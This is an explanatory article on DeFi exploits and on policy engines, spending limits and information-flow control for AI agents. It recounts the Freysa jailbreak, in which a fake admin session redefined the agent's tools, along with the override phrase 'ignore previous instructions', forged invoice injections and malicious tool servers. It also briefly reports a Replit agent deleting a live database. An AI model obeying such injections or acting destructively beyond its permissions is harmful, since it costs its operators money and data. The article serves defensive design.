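If the checked shift reports no overflow, dividing its result by 2⁶⁴ should give back n. This property fails for n = 2¹⁹², where the shift returns 0 without reporting an overflow. The function is only a few lines long, so a prover would probably have found this counterexample quickly. Dedaub describes several audits but no formal verification. In early 2023, OtterSec's auditors noticed that an earlier version, written for Aptos, shifted n without checking it. Cetus's developers added the check the auditors recommended, but introduced the wrong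 threshold when they moved the code to Sui a couple of months later. OtterSec and MoveBit audited the Sui version and missed the error, as did Zellic in April 2025, though the library may have been outside Zellic's scope.

### Balancer: rounding errors that add up

On 3 November 2025 attackers took $121.1 million from Balancer, an exchange on several blockchains, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, which reports figures from Balancer's post-mortem. Rekt's *Balancer* gives a figure of $128 million, which may include attacks by copycats and attacks on other exchanges that used the same code.

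The vulnerable pools hold tokens that trade at known rates. When a trader asks for an exact amount of a token, the pool multiplies it by an exchange rate, drops the fraction, and uses the result to calculate what the trader owes. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), at the security company OpenZeppelin, found a rate of about 1.058 in an attack transaction. At that rate, the error depends heavily on the amount:

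| Units requested | Exact product | After rounding | Understated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

A unit here can be as small as a billionth of a billionth of a token, so the error is normally worth nothing. The attacker therefore had to make the pool tiny first. Each pool issues shares, which traders could exchange for the pool's contents. Balancer let traders owe shares to its central vault during a batch of swaps and settle at the end. The attacker exchanged borrowed shares for almost everything in the pool, then made swaps that took 17 units from a balance of 18, underpaying each time.

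Each underpayment lowered the share value that the pool calculated. Rekt counts more than 65 small swaps in a single transaction. The actual cuts may have varied, but 65 cuts of 5% each would leave less than 4% of the original value. The attacker then paid the depressed price to buy back the shares he owed, and kept what he had taken from the pool.

Certora had formally verified parts of these pools in 2022. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists two properties that it had proved: users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody can create shares without adding assets. Neither property says anything about the price of a swap. Certora names two further properties that would have caught the error:

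```
round trip:   swap x of token A for token B,
              then swap all of that B back for A
              check that the trader ends with at most x

share value:  run any operation
              check that the value of one share has not fallen
```

Choosing the right property might not have been enough. To make the proof manageable, Certora had replaced the pool's arithmetic with simplified functions, which it admits can hide small rounding errors. For the next version of Balancer, Certora proved the round-trip property only for a simplified pool, because the full calculations were too complex for the tool.

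Trail of Bits reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool in 2021 but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Its 2022 review of the vulnerable pools did not cover the mathematics library. Brener and colleagues point to a warning in the original code's comments that the rounding was harmless only as long as nobody changed the scaling function. Balancer's developers later added pools that changed it, and OpenZeppelin's audits did not cover those pools. If this warning had been written as a property that a tool checked after every change, the new pools would have failed the check.

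### Bybit: signers who approved new rules

The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 after authorised signers approved a transaction that replaced their wallet's logic. Noda cites this loss as a reason to formally verify smart contracts, but it is a poor example because the attackers didn't need an error in the contract's arithmetic or signature check.

In a wallet with replaceable rules, one contract holds the money and stores the address of a second contract, which contains the rules. Anyone who can overwrite that address can replace every rule at once, including the one that requires signatures. Proving the obvious property, that no transaction runs without enough valid signatures, would not have prevented the loss, because the transaction that caused it had enough. The wallet lacked a limit on what the signers could approve, such as a rule forbidding changes to the logic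 or delaying them by two days. The signers also needed a reliable way to see what they were signing, which no proof about the contract can provide.

### A limit on total outflow

A limit on the tokens leaving the pools could have reduced the losses at Cetus and Balancer, even though nobody knew about the errors. Suppose Cetus's pools could pay out at most $5 million an hour more than they took in. Cetus disabled its main pools within 30 minutes of the first attack, so the loss would have been about $5 million, or up to $10 million if the hourly limit had reset during that time. The limit would apply to tokens as they left, so the faulty liquidity calculation would not have affected it.

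A limit would also have helped at Balancer, because the main attack was fast. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, put it at under 30 minutes. Rekt reports that the attacker first credited the money to an internal account in Balancer's vault and withdrew it in a second transaction, so the vault would have to count withdrawals from internal accounts too. Each blockchain would also need its own limit, because contracts on different blockchains cannot update a shared counter in one step. Trail of Bits counts nine affected blockchains, so a limit of $5 million on each would have allowed a total loss of $45 million.

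Such a limit also inconveniences honest users. Depositors who want to leave during a panic would have to queue, and a rich attacker could use up each hour's limit by withdrawing his own money. A limit in dollars depends on a price feed, which may fail as Citigroup's did. The designer can avoid the feed by limiting withdrawals from each pool to a percentage of each token it holds, but this requires many separate limits.

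A spending limit inside Bybit's wallet would not have survived the theft, because the transaction the signers approved replaced the wallet's code. The limit would have had to be in a contract which that transaction could not change. For example, Bybit could have kept most of the money in a second contract that paid the wallet no more than a fixed amount per day. A thief who controlled the wallet could then have taken only its contents and the daily payments until somebody stopped them. But the limit would also have prevented Bybit from drawing more on a day when many customers wanted their money back.

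### The power to change the rules

A smart contract with no exceptions to its rules enforces them even when they are wrong. If someone sends tokens to a mistyped address, no bank can recall the payment. If a wallet can pay only one supplier and that supplier loses its key, the wallet's money is stuck unless the owners can edit the list of allowed recipients. OpenZeppelin warns that a transaction can become locked if its arithmetic aborts on an unexpected value. In a contract that can't be changed, that transaction may be the only way to withdraw money. Many designers therefore keep a key that can pause or replace the contract.

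A pause limited the losses in the Balancer attack. SecurityWeek reports that the attack mainly affected older pools whose "pause window", the period in which someone could stop them, had closed. Newer pools contained the same error but could still be paused. Rekt reports that an automatic monitor froze them about 20 minutes after the first alert, which protected $19.3 million, according to AMBCrypto. According to Certora's timeline, its engineers identified the cause almost three hours after the attack began, so the pause took effect long before anyone could have repaired the code.

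A pause key requires less trust than an upgrade key. It can only make the contract refuse more transfers, and Schneider showed that refusing more transfers never violates a safety property. A thief with this key could lock up other people's money but not take it. Balancer's pause even let large depositors withdraw their funds. An upgrade key can repair any error, but it can also remove every limit, so everyone who holds it becomes part of the trusted computing base. It therefore makes sense to let one person pause a contract immediately but to require several signatures and a public waiting period for an upgrade. Owners could treat a spending limit the same way, so that reductions take effect at once and increases take effect after two days. The delay would stop a thief from lifting the limit and emptying the account in one session, which is possible under the European rules on instant payments.

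The people who run the blockchain can also intervene, whatever the contract's designers decided. On Sui, operators called validators process transactions, and their votes are weighted by the coins staked with them. After the Cetus attack, validators with more than a third of the stake refused to process the attacker's transactions, which froze about $162 million. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) records that validators with 90.9% of the stake then approved a change to Sui's software that moved this money without the attacker's signature.

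The change covered only two specified transactions, and the money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys. Still, a majority that can make this exception can make another, so every contract on Sui depends on the validators not changing the rules. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compares the vote to an earlier one to restore money stolen from the DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. That vote split the Ethereum community.

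Powers like these account for much of the $45.7 million that AMBCrypto counts as protected or recovered after the Balancer attack. StakeWise issues some of the stolen tokens, and the organisation behind it took back about $19 million worth through emergency transactions that needed several signatures. In February 2026, BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) still put the recovered amount at about $45 million, out of more than $125 million.

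Someone must then decide who gets the recovered money. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, proposed that depositors claim their share of about $8 million within 180 days and release Balancer from liability. The community could later reassign any unclaimed money. Some depositors objected that the money was theirs and Balancer should simply send it back.

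## Spending limits on AI agents

The delegate in the wallet module could be an AI model, because the module checks every payment itself. Companies that don't use blockchains can put the same kind of check in front of an ordinary payment service. For example, an online shop might use a language model as a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop wants the agent to refund no more than $200 a day.

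The shop could write this limit into the model's instructions, which would influence what the model requests but wouldn't block a request. Or it could put a policy engine between the model and the payment service. A policy engine is a program that allows or refuses each requested action according to written rules. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* proposed an engine of this kind in 2024. Its system checks each action against the rules before the agent takes it. It doesn't try to detect prompt injections, but an injection that fools the model still can't cause a forbidden action.

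### Freysa: a limit in the instructions

In November 2024, a public game called Freysa tested a limit of the first kind. A language model controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had a tool, approveTransfer, that sent the whole pool to the player. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes the model's instructions, under which sending the money would always count as failure: "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." Players paid $10 for the first message and 0.78% more for each one after that, and 70% of the fees went into the pool.

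The 482nd message won the pool of $47,316. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) extracted what he thinks was the winning conversation from the site's code. The player's message imitated the start of a new session in an administrator's terminal and redefined the tools, so that approveTransfer was for incoming money and rejectTransfer was for outgoing money. The player then offered to contribute $100, and the model called approveTransfer. Under the new definitions, this call was consistent with protecting the pool, but the tool's code had not changed, so it paid out everything.

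A policy engine with a $200 limit would have blocked this payment, because the engine checks only the requested transfer, not the conversation that led to it.

Newer models resist such tricks better. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a later contest in which people emailed an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret. The agent had instructions not to reveal it, and all 6,000 attempts failed. This is good evidence that instructions now work much of the time, but it doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, all 6,000 would still fail about 55% of the time. A shop might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing a $200 refund, but not of giving an attacker unlimited access to its bank account.

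### A $10,000 refund on a $149 order

In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (2026), Google's Saboo and Dong published a demonstration agent that handles refunds. In their scenario, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. They call instructions "soft constraints" and put three defences outside the model. The agent signs every change to the database, a sandbox without network access runs any code the agent writes, and a gateway checks the text going into and out of the model.

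To enforce the refund limit, the gateway's published code blocks any database command containing "update orders" unless the text "149.00" appears somewhere in it. This stops the refund of 10000.00 in Saboo and Dong's test, but the code never compares two amounts. It would allow a refund of 5149.00, because "5149.00" contains "149.00", and block a legitimate $80 refund on another order.

The gateway also searches messages for a list of suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The customer in the scenario writes "Ignore all previous instructions", which matches none of them.

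The code is a demonstration, and a real shop would presumably write a better rule. But it shows that moving a check outside the model isn't enough if the check tests the wrong thing, as Citigroup's limit per stock did. The signatures don't help either, because an agent tricked by a customer into requesting a $10,000 refund still signs it with its genuine key. A signature identifies the agent that made a change and exposes later tampering, but it isn't evidence that the refund was right.

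### Checking each refund

A better engine lets the model supply only an order number and an amount, a:

```
refund(order, a):
    o ← this order's record in the shop's database
    require o.customer = customer logged in to this chat
    in one atomic step:
        require 0 < a ≤ o.paid − o.refunded
        require a ≤ 200 − total
        o.refunded ← o.refunded + a
        total ← total + a
    ask the payment service to send a
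        to the card that paid for the order
```

At midnight, `total` returns to 0. Suppose the customer with the $149 order gets the model to request a $10,000 refund. The engine looks up the order, finds that the customer paid $149, and rejects the request. If the model then requests $149, the engine allows it, and `total` becomes 149. A second request for the same order fails because nothing is left to refund. If another customer then asks for $80, the engine rejects the request because only $51 remains for the day, and the shop has to send it to an employee or wait until the next day.

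The engine raises `total` before it contacts the payment service, as the bank reserves money before sending it. Each refund also needs its own identifier, as each of the bank's transfers does.

Apart from the order number and the amount, every value in the check comes from a source the model can't write to. The customer's identity comes from the login, and refunds go to the card used for the purchase, so no message can redirect the money to a thief. An agent that pays new suppliers can't rely on a stored card. The shop must also check whether any of the agent's other tools can edit order records. If one can, a customer could persuade the model to change `o.paid` from 149 to 10,000 and then request the refund.

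The payment service accepts only requests that carry a secret key. A separate service should hold this key and accept instructions only from the engine. If the model or one of its tools could read the key, it could make payments without passing the check.

Tools are a serious risk for agents that can spend money. Many agents get their tools from programs called servers, which they connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentBound* that these servers often run with the agent's full privileges. One of their examples looks like a Google Maps server but secretly contacts an attacker's address. A server like that could also read a payment key stored on the same machine.

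AgentBound confines each server to a declared list of files, network addresses and secrets, which adds an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. It can generate the lists from the servers' code, but people still have to check them. The developers who reviewed generated lists for their own servers found about 81% correct.

### Cedar

Amazon sells a policy engine for agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks each one against policies before allowing it. The policies are written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* gives an example policy that lets users with the role "refund-agent" issue a refund if the amount is below 200.

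Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits or that any policy forbids, whatever order the policies are in. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an Amazon article, adds that Cedar policies contain no loops and can't open files or use the network. These restrictions make evaluation fast and policies easier to analyse.

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, the proof language that Tether also uses. They proved that the model refuses requests by default, that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy, and that policies which pass Cedar's validator can't cause type errors, such as comparing a number with a name. A separate program, written in Rust, evaluates policies in production. The developers test it by giving it and the Lean model many random inputs and comparing the answers. They therefore rely on testing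 to show that the program matches the model, whereas seL4's developers proved that their program matches its specification.

The proofs show that Cedar applies policies correctly, but not that a policy does what the shop wants. With the rule "amount below 200", an agent could issue a thousand refunds of $199 in a day. A daily limit needs the running total, here in cents:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
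when {
    principal.role == "refund-agent" &&
    context.amount > 0 &&
    context.spentToday + context.amount <= 20000
};
```

The program that calls Cedar supplies the values in `context`. Cedar policies have no side effects, so they can't update `spentToday`. The calling program must keep the counter and make the check and the update atomic.

The limit should also be a condition in a "permit" policy rather than a separate "forbid" policy, because Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. If `spentToday` is missing, Cedar ignores the policy above and refuses the refund by default. If the shop had instead permitted all refunds and added a second policy forbidding those over the limit, Cedar could ignore the prohibition when the total was missing and allow a refund of any amount.

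Amazon has since extended Cedar to cover sequences of actions. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes Dogwood, a language that embeds Cedar and adds features such as rate limits, time windows and required earlier steps. A limit on the number of refunds caps the total refunded only if the size of each refund is also limited. For example, a limit of ten refunds a day, each at most $20, caps the daily total at $200, but it would also block the $149 refund.

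Amazon also lets customers write a policy in ordinary language, which its service converts to Cedar. Someone needs to check the Cedar version, because "no more than $200 a day" could easily become a limit of $200 per refund. Since June 2026, policies can use Amazon's Guardrails, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). Some of these filters for harmful or sensitive content are learned, so a policy that depends on one can fail even if Cedar evaluates it correctly.

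### Signed mandates

The refund engine protects a shop from its own agent. When a customer's agent buys from a shop, the shop and the payment company also need evidence that the customer authorised the purchase. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to provide this evidence. In the announced design, a customer who is present signs a "cart mandate" with the exact items and price. A customer who wants the agent to buy something later signs an "intent mandate" with conditions, such as a maximum price.

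The customer's signature covers the terms of the purchase, so if someone changes the price from $149 to $10,000 after the customer has signed, the signature no longer matches and the payment company can refuse the payment. This check works whatever the agent's reasons for requesting the payment, provided the agent can't use the customer's signing key.

But a signature doesn't show that the purchase is a good one. A seller could plant text on a product page that makes the agent recommend an overpriced item, and the customer might sign for it. A mandate to spend up to $200 caps the total only if someone records what the agent has already spent under it. Without that record, the agent could reuse a valid mandate. Mondex needed sequence numbers to prevent the same kind of reuse.

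### How many rules a program can enforce

Spending limits are easy to turn into code, but a company has many other rules for its agents. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how many of these rules ordinary program checks could enforce. They call such checks symbolic guardrails, in contrast to guardrails in which another AI model judges the agent.

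Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no rules and 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven contained rules precise enough to verify. The researchers examined two of the seven in detail, an airline's customer-service agent (τ²-Bench) and a voice assistant for cars (CAR-bench). They also added MedAgentBench, a medical-records benchmark that had no security rules, and used AI models to write some for it.

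Program checks could enforce 42 of the 51 airline rules, 17 of the 18 car rules and 34 of the 57 medical rules, or 74% overall. Of these 93 rules, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the checks. In both cases the model's instructions contained all the rules.

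| Benchmark | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break a rule, it did so in 62% of runs without checks. With checks, the rate was zero in every test, but this wasn't an independent measurement. The researchers defined a violation as an action that the checks would reject, so an agent with the checks can't commit one.

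Task completion rose in all four comparisons, which is a more informative result because guardrails might have made the agents less useful. The airline test had only 50 tasks, though, so its gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a refused action comes with an error message, which lets the agent try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

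The airline check also has a weakness. The program confirms that a customer owns a ticket by comparing the ticket's owner with a user ID that the model supplies. A thief who knows the owner's ID might get the model to supply it, and the check would pass. A real airline should take the ID from the customer's login.

The 74% is an estimate of what programs could enforce, and someone still has to write the rules. The team implemented only 23 of the 34 medical rules as new checks. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right units for each drug. The rules that no program could enforce involved things like tone, made-up information and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking requires judgement. A program could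 instead block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but few customers would know to do that.

### A claim of zero attack success

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that their system, Executable Proof-Constrained Action, let no attacks through and blocked no legitimate actions in their tests. The agent must express each action in a fixed format, such as "pay 600". A program turns this request into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and a set of fixed rules. If it isn't, the system refuses the action.

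In the main test, an agent may pay out 500 yuan a day. The state contains the total paid o, the limit ℓ, and the agent's privilege level p, which is 1. There are two rules:

- o ≤ ℓ
- if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10.

Wu and colleagues tested 90 scripted cases. In 30, the agent tried to exceed the spending limit by splitting a payment. In another 30, it tried to change the limit or raise its own privilege, and the remaining 30 were legitimate payments. With five AI models playing the agent, the system made no mistakes. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs.

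The paper's results imply that a system that checks each payment separately stopped half of the attacks with four of the five models. Such a system can't detect a split payment because it doesn't keep a total. A simple counter, like `total` in the refund engine, would have been a fairer comparison, and it would also have stopped every split payment. Given the proof, the prototype's perfect score is expected, so the tests mostly confirm that the prototype follows its rules in these 90 cases.

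The proof explicitly assumes that the formula describes exactly what the action will do, with no side effects, and that the model cannot change the rules or the recorded state. The system must also check every action. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof covers only the rules someone has written, so an agent can exploit a missing rule.

Their published rules appear to have such a gap, because the proof relies on o never falling but neither rule requires a payment to be positive. A payment of −500 would therefore defeat the limit, as it does in a transfer cap without the condition a > 0. The prototype may reject negative amounts elsewhere in its code.

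The system allows an action if the solver finds at least one way of filling in the unknown values that satisfies the rules. This is safe if the request and the state fix every value. But if a payment of 500 carries a fee that the formula leaves open, the solver can set the fee to 0, and the system will approve the payment even if the real fee is 3 and takes the total to 503, over the limit. It would be safer to check whether any possible values break the rules, as the Certora Prover does for smart contracts.

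The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for an AI model acting as judge, so speed is not a reason to leave the decision to a model.

### Fifty agents at $200 a day

Now suppose the shop runs 50 refund agents, each with its own limit of $200 a day. Together they can refund 50 × $200 = $10,000 a day without any agent exceeding its limit. The agents probably all run the same model with the same instructions, so a thief who finds a message that deceives one can probably deceive the others by opening 50 chats and sending the same message in each.

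The engine also checks each refund against the order, so the thief needs $10,000 worth of real orders. He then keeps the goods and gets his money back.

If honest customers receive about $2,000 a day in refunds, the shop might set a limit of $3,000 for all agents together:

| Rule | Most the agents can refund in a day |
| --- | --- |
| $200 per refund | no fixed limit |
| $200 per agent | $10,000 with 50 agents |
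| $200 per agent, with new agents started on demand | no fixed limit |
| $60 per agent | $3,000 with 50 agents |
| $200 per agent and $3,000 in total | $3,000 |

If the shop starts a new agent for every chat, each agent's total starts at 0, so the limit per agent no longer limits the shop's total loss. Dividing the $3,000 equally among the agents limits the loss without a shared counter, but each share is then too small to refund the $149 order.

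A shared counter avoids this. Let sᵢ be the amount agent i has refunded today and S the total for all agents. The engine allows a refund of a only if a > 0, sᵢ + a ≤ 200 and S + a ≤ 3,000. It checks these conditions and updates sᵢ and S in one atomic step. By the same induction as for the transfer cap, S never exceeds 3,000, however many agents there are.

Under the shared limit, however, 15 deceived agents can use up the whole $3,000 and leave nothing for the other 35 agents' honest customers. The shop could also limit each customer to $200 across all agents. The thief would then need 15 accounts, each with its own orders, to use up the money.

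### Harm within the limit

A customer who falsely claims that a $149 item arrived broken can get a refund that satisfies every rule. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse that stays within the policy. The shop could reduce such losses by requiring the customer to return the item first and having a program check the warehouse's records for it. For items that aren't worth returning, someone has to judge whether the customer is telling the truth.

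A spending limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment. Bühler and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a live database at Replit, a software company. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would have prevented this.

Promises are harder to control because an agent can make them with words alone. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. They suggest that for important messages, such as confirming that a ticket has been cancelled, a program display fixed text instead of text written by the model.

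Finally, a shop will want to make exceptions. Suppose the engine sends every refund it refuses to an employee, who can approve it. If the 50 agents each produce four such requests a day, the employee sees 200. If 199 of them are legitimate, the employee may start approving them all without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with the 711 warnings, and the hard limit would then be a soft one.

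The engine can make careless approval less dangerous. It should show the employee the order, the amount paid and earlier refunds directly from the database, because a deceived model might write a convincing but false explanation. It can also cap the total exceptions the employee can approve at, say, $1,000 a day. The shop can then refund at most $4,000 a day, even if the employee approves everything.

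## CaMeL and information-flow control: who may decide where money goes

Suppose a customer with a $1,000 daily cap asks an AI agent to "pay the invoice in my inbox". Her electrician has billed her $400, but a thief has sent her a copy of the bill with his own account number on it. If the agent pays the copy, $400 goes to the thief, even though the payment stays within the cap and the agent signs the request with its genuine key.

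The refund engine didn't have this problem because the shop sent each refund back to the card that paid for the order, but a bill has no such card. The customer could restrict the agent to a list of approved accounts, but that would also block the first payment to any new supplier. A less restrictive safeguard has to track where the account number came from. Information-flow control labels data by source or secrecy, and restricts what the labelled data may influence or where it may go.

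### A program written before anyone reads the email

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich applied this idea to AI agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two language models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed earlier. One model, the planner, sees the customer's request and a description of the tools, but never the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. In simplified form, the program for the invoice might be:

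```
mail    = find_email("invoice")
invoice = ask_reader(mail, "amount and account number")
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The other model, the reader, receives the email and returns the two values. It has no tools, so a malicious email can only make it return wrong values.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the planner's code and keeps track of where each value came from:

| Value | Source | Label |
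| --- | --- | --- |
| The search term "invoice" | the customer's request | trusted |
| `mail` | the inbox | untrusted |
| `invoice.amount` and `invoice.account` | the reader, from `mail` | untrusted |

The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. The policy for `pay` might accept an amount from an email but require the account number to come from the customer or her address book. Here the number came from an email, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the customer to confirm it.

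If the electrician's account number is already in the address book, the planner can write a program that takes the number from there and only the amount from the email. A forged bill could then make the customer overpay her electrician, up to the cap, but could not send money to the thief.

The thief could instead write "send another $400 to this account" in the email. That fails even without labels, because the program contains only one payment and the reader cannot make any. The forged account number is harder to stop because it only changes who receives a payment the program was already going to make.

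### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that the agent can make only the tool calls in the program the planner wrote before any attacker's text arrived. It also guarantees that the interpreter makes a call only if the labels on its arguments satisfy the policy for that tool. Neither guarantee requires the models to recognise an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as treating the language model as a black box.

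The first promise gives little protection if the planner writes a very flexible program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, tested CaMeL by asking it to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could use whichever tool the file named. With the policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose the action.

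The trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the policies, the tools and whatever assigns the first label to each piece of data. This initial labelling is easy to get wrong. If the thief persuades the customer to paste his text into her request, CaMeL treats it as hers. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found the labelling step under-specified in every system they surveyed.

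The planner needs less trust, because the interpreter checks its program too. But the planner can still misunderstand the request and pay the plumber instead of the electrician. The interpreter wouldn't catch this mistake, because both account numbers would carry a trusted label. CaMeL also doesn't protect text that the customer reads. A malicious email can produce a misleading summary, and the customer may act on it herself.

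CaMeL's designers did not prove that the interpreter tracks information correctly, and they called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues found that some programs could leak secrets despite the labels. One cause, an old problem in this field, is that a program can reveal a secret by not doing something, while the interpreter labels only what the program does. Another is that CaMeL restarts failed programs from code outside the part that tracks labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python's flexibility makes programs hard to analyse in advance, and proposes a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

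### Why one run is not enough

Such a proof would establish noninterference, which means that changing untrusted inputs cannot change protected outputs. For the invoice, the untrusted input is the inbox and the protected output is the account that receives the money. If two runs have the same request and address book but different emails, the money must go to the same account in both. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies the same idea to secrets.

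A single run cannot show whether noninterference holds. Suppose the agent pays $400 to account 1111, the electrician's real account, and the email gives the same number. The program may have taken the number from the address book or copied it from the email. The payment is the same either way, but if the email had given 2222, only the program that used the address book would still have paid 1111. A monitor that observes only the actions in one run cannot distinguish these programs, which is why Schneider's monitors cannot enforce noninterference.

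Labels give the monitor information beyond the actions themselves. CaMeL's interpreter would reject the copied number because it came from the email, even though the number is correct, so labels can block a harmless payment. They can also miss an influence, as in the programs where Garby and colleagues found that secrets leak, so passing CaMeL's checks doesn't guarantee noninterference.

A language model can take different actions in response to the same request, so noninterference has to compare the probabilities of the outcomes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACE* that no finite set of test runs can settle such a comparison.

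### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

CaMeL's planner has to write a program that covers every case in advance. Most agents instead choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how to keep this way of working. This is hard because once the model has read an untrusted email, the email may influence everything the model does next, so all its later tool calls have to count as untrusted.

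Their system, Microsoft's FIDES, avoids this by storing untrusted tool results in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract the amount from it. FIDES labels each argument of a call separately, so a policy can accept an untrusted amount and still require a trusted account number.

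Its secrecy labels list who may read each item. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla.

FIDES can also limit which answers the second model can give. The planner might ask which of five saved suppliers sent the bill and allow only those five names. A forged email could then lead the agent to pay the wrong supplier, but it could not add the thief's account to the list. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a policy can treat it as safe enough to act on. Whether it is safe depends on the question, since the answer to "Is this bill due today?" can decide whether $400 leaves the account.

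Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from copying a secret into a message that outsiders can read. This is weaker than noninterference, because the secret can still affect which tools the agent uses, and an outsider who sees that choice may learn something about the secret. Costa and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because, under full noninterference, an agent that might have read a secret could hardly take any action that outsiders can see.

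### LLMbda: noninterference for every program

Garby and colleagues proved a form of full noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. In LLMbda, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If the model writes code after reading an untrusted email, that code runs with an untrusted label, and everything it computes is also labeled untrusted.

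The theorem compares two starting points, x and y, which differ only in data that a given observer may not see or depend on. For the invoice, x and y could be the same request with two different inboxes, and the observer could be someone who looks only at trusted results. Let Pₓ(o) be the probability that a run from x finishes with outcome o, as this observer sees it, and P_y(o) the same for y. Then there are numbers Q(o), adding up to at most 1, such that for every outcome o:

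Pₓ(o) ≤ Q(o) and P_y(o) ≤ Q(o)

If every run finishes, the probabilities Pₓ(o) add up to 1, and so do the P_y(o). Pₓ and P_y must then both equal Q, so the inbox does not affect the probability of any trusted outcome.

The theorem allows a small effect when some runs don't finish, for example because a check stops them. Suppose that 90% of runs finish with the genuine bill in the inbox and 80% with the forged one. The values of Q add up to at most 100% and those of P_y to 80%, so Q can exceed P_y by at most 20 percentage points in total. No outcome can therefore be more than 20 points more likely with the genuine bill than with the forged one, or more than 10 points more likely with the forged one.

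The theorem covers every program in the language, including those the model writes during a run. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and also proved that the interpreter, which calls the model, follows the language's definition. Cedar's developers rely on testing for the equivalent check. The main gap is that the proof treats tools and data sources as part of the LLMbda program. A real bank's payment service is outside the program, and the proof doesn't cover whether somebody has connected the two correctly.

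### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, office work, travel and the messaging service Slack. Each of its 629 security tests pairs a task with an attack hidden in the data the agent reads.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Its models read and wrote about 2.8 times as much text in total. The benchmark recorded two successful attacks, but CaMeL's designers reported none of the kind they had set out to stop. In one, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which was wrongly scored as following the attacker's instructions. In the other, the agent learned from a document whom to pay.

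FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when its policies were on. It completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic agent that also had to obey policies. Hiding data made the work slightly harder, which lowered performance by 6.3% with policies off. Without policies, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through.

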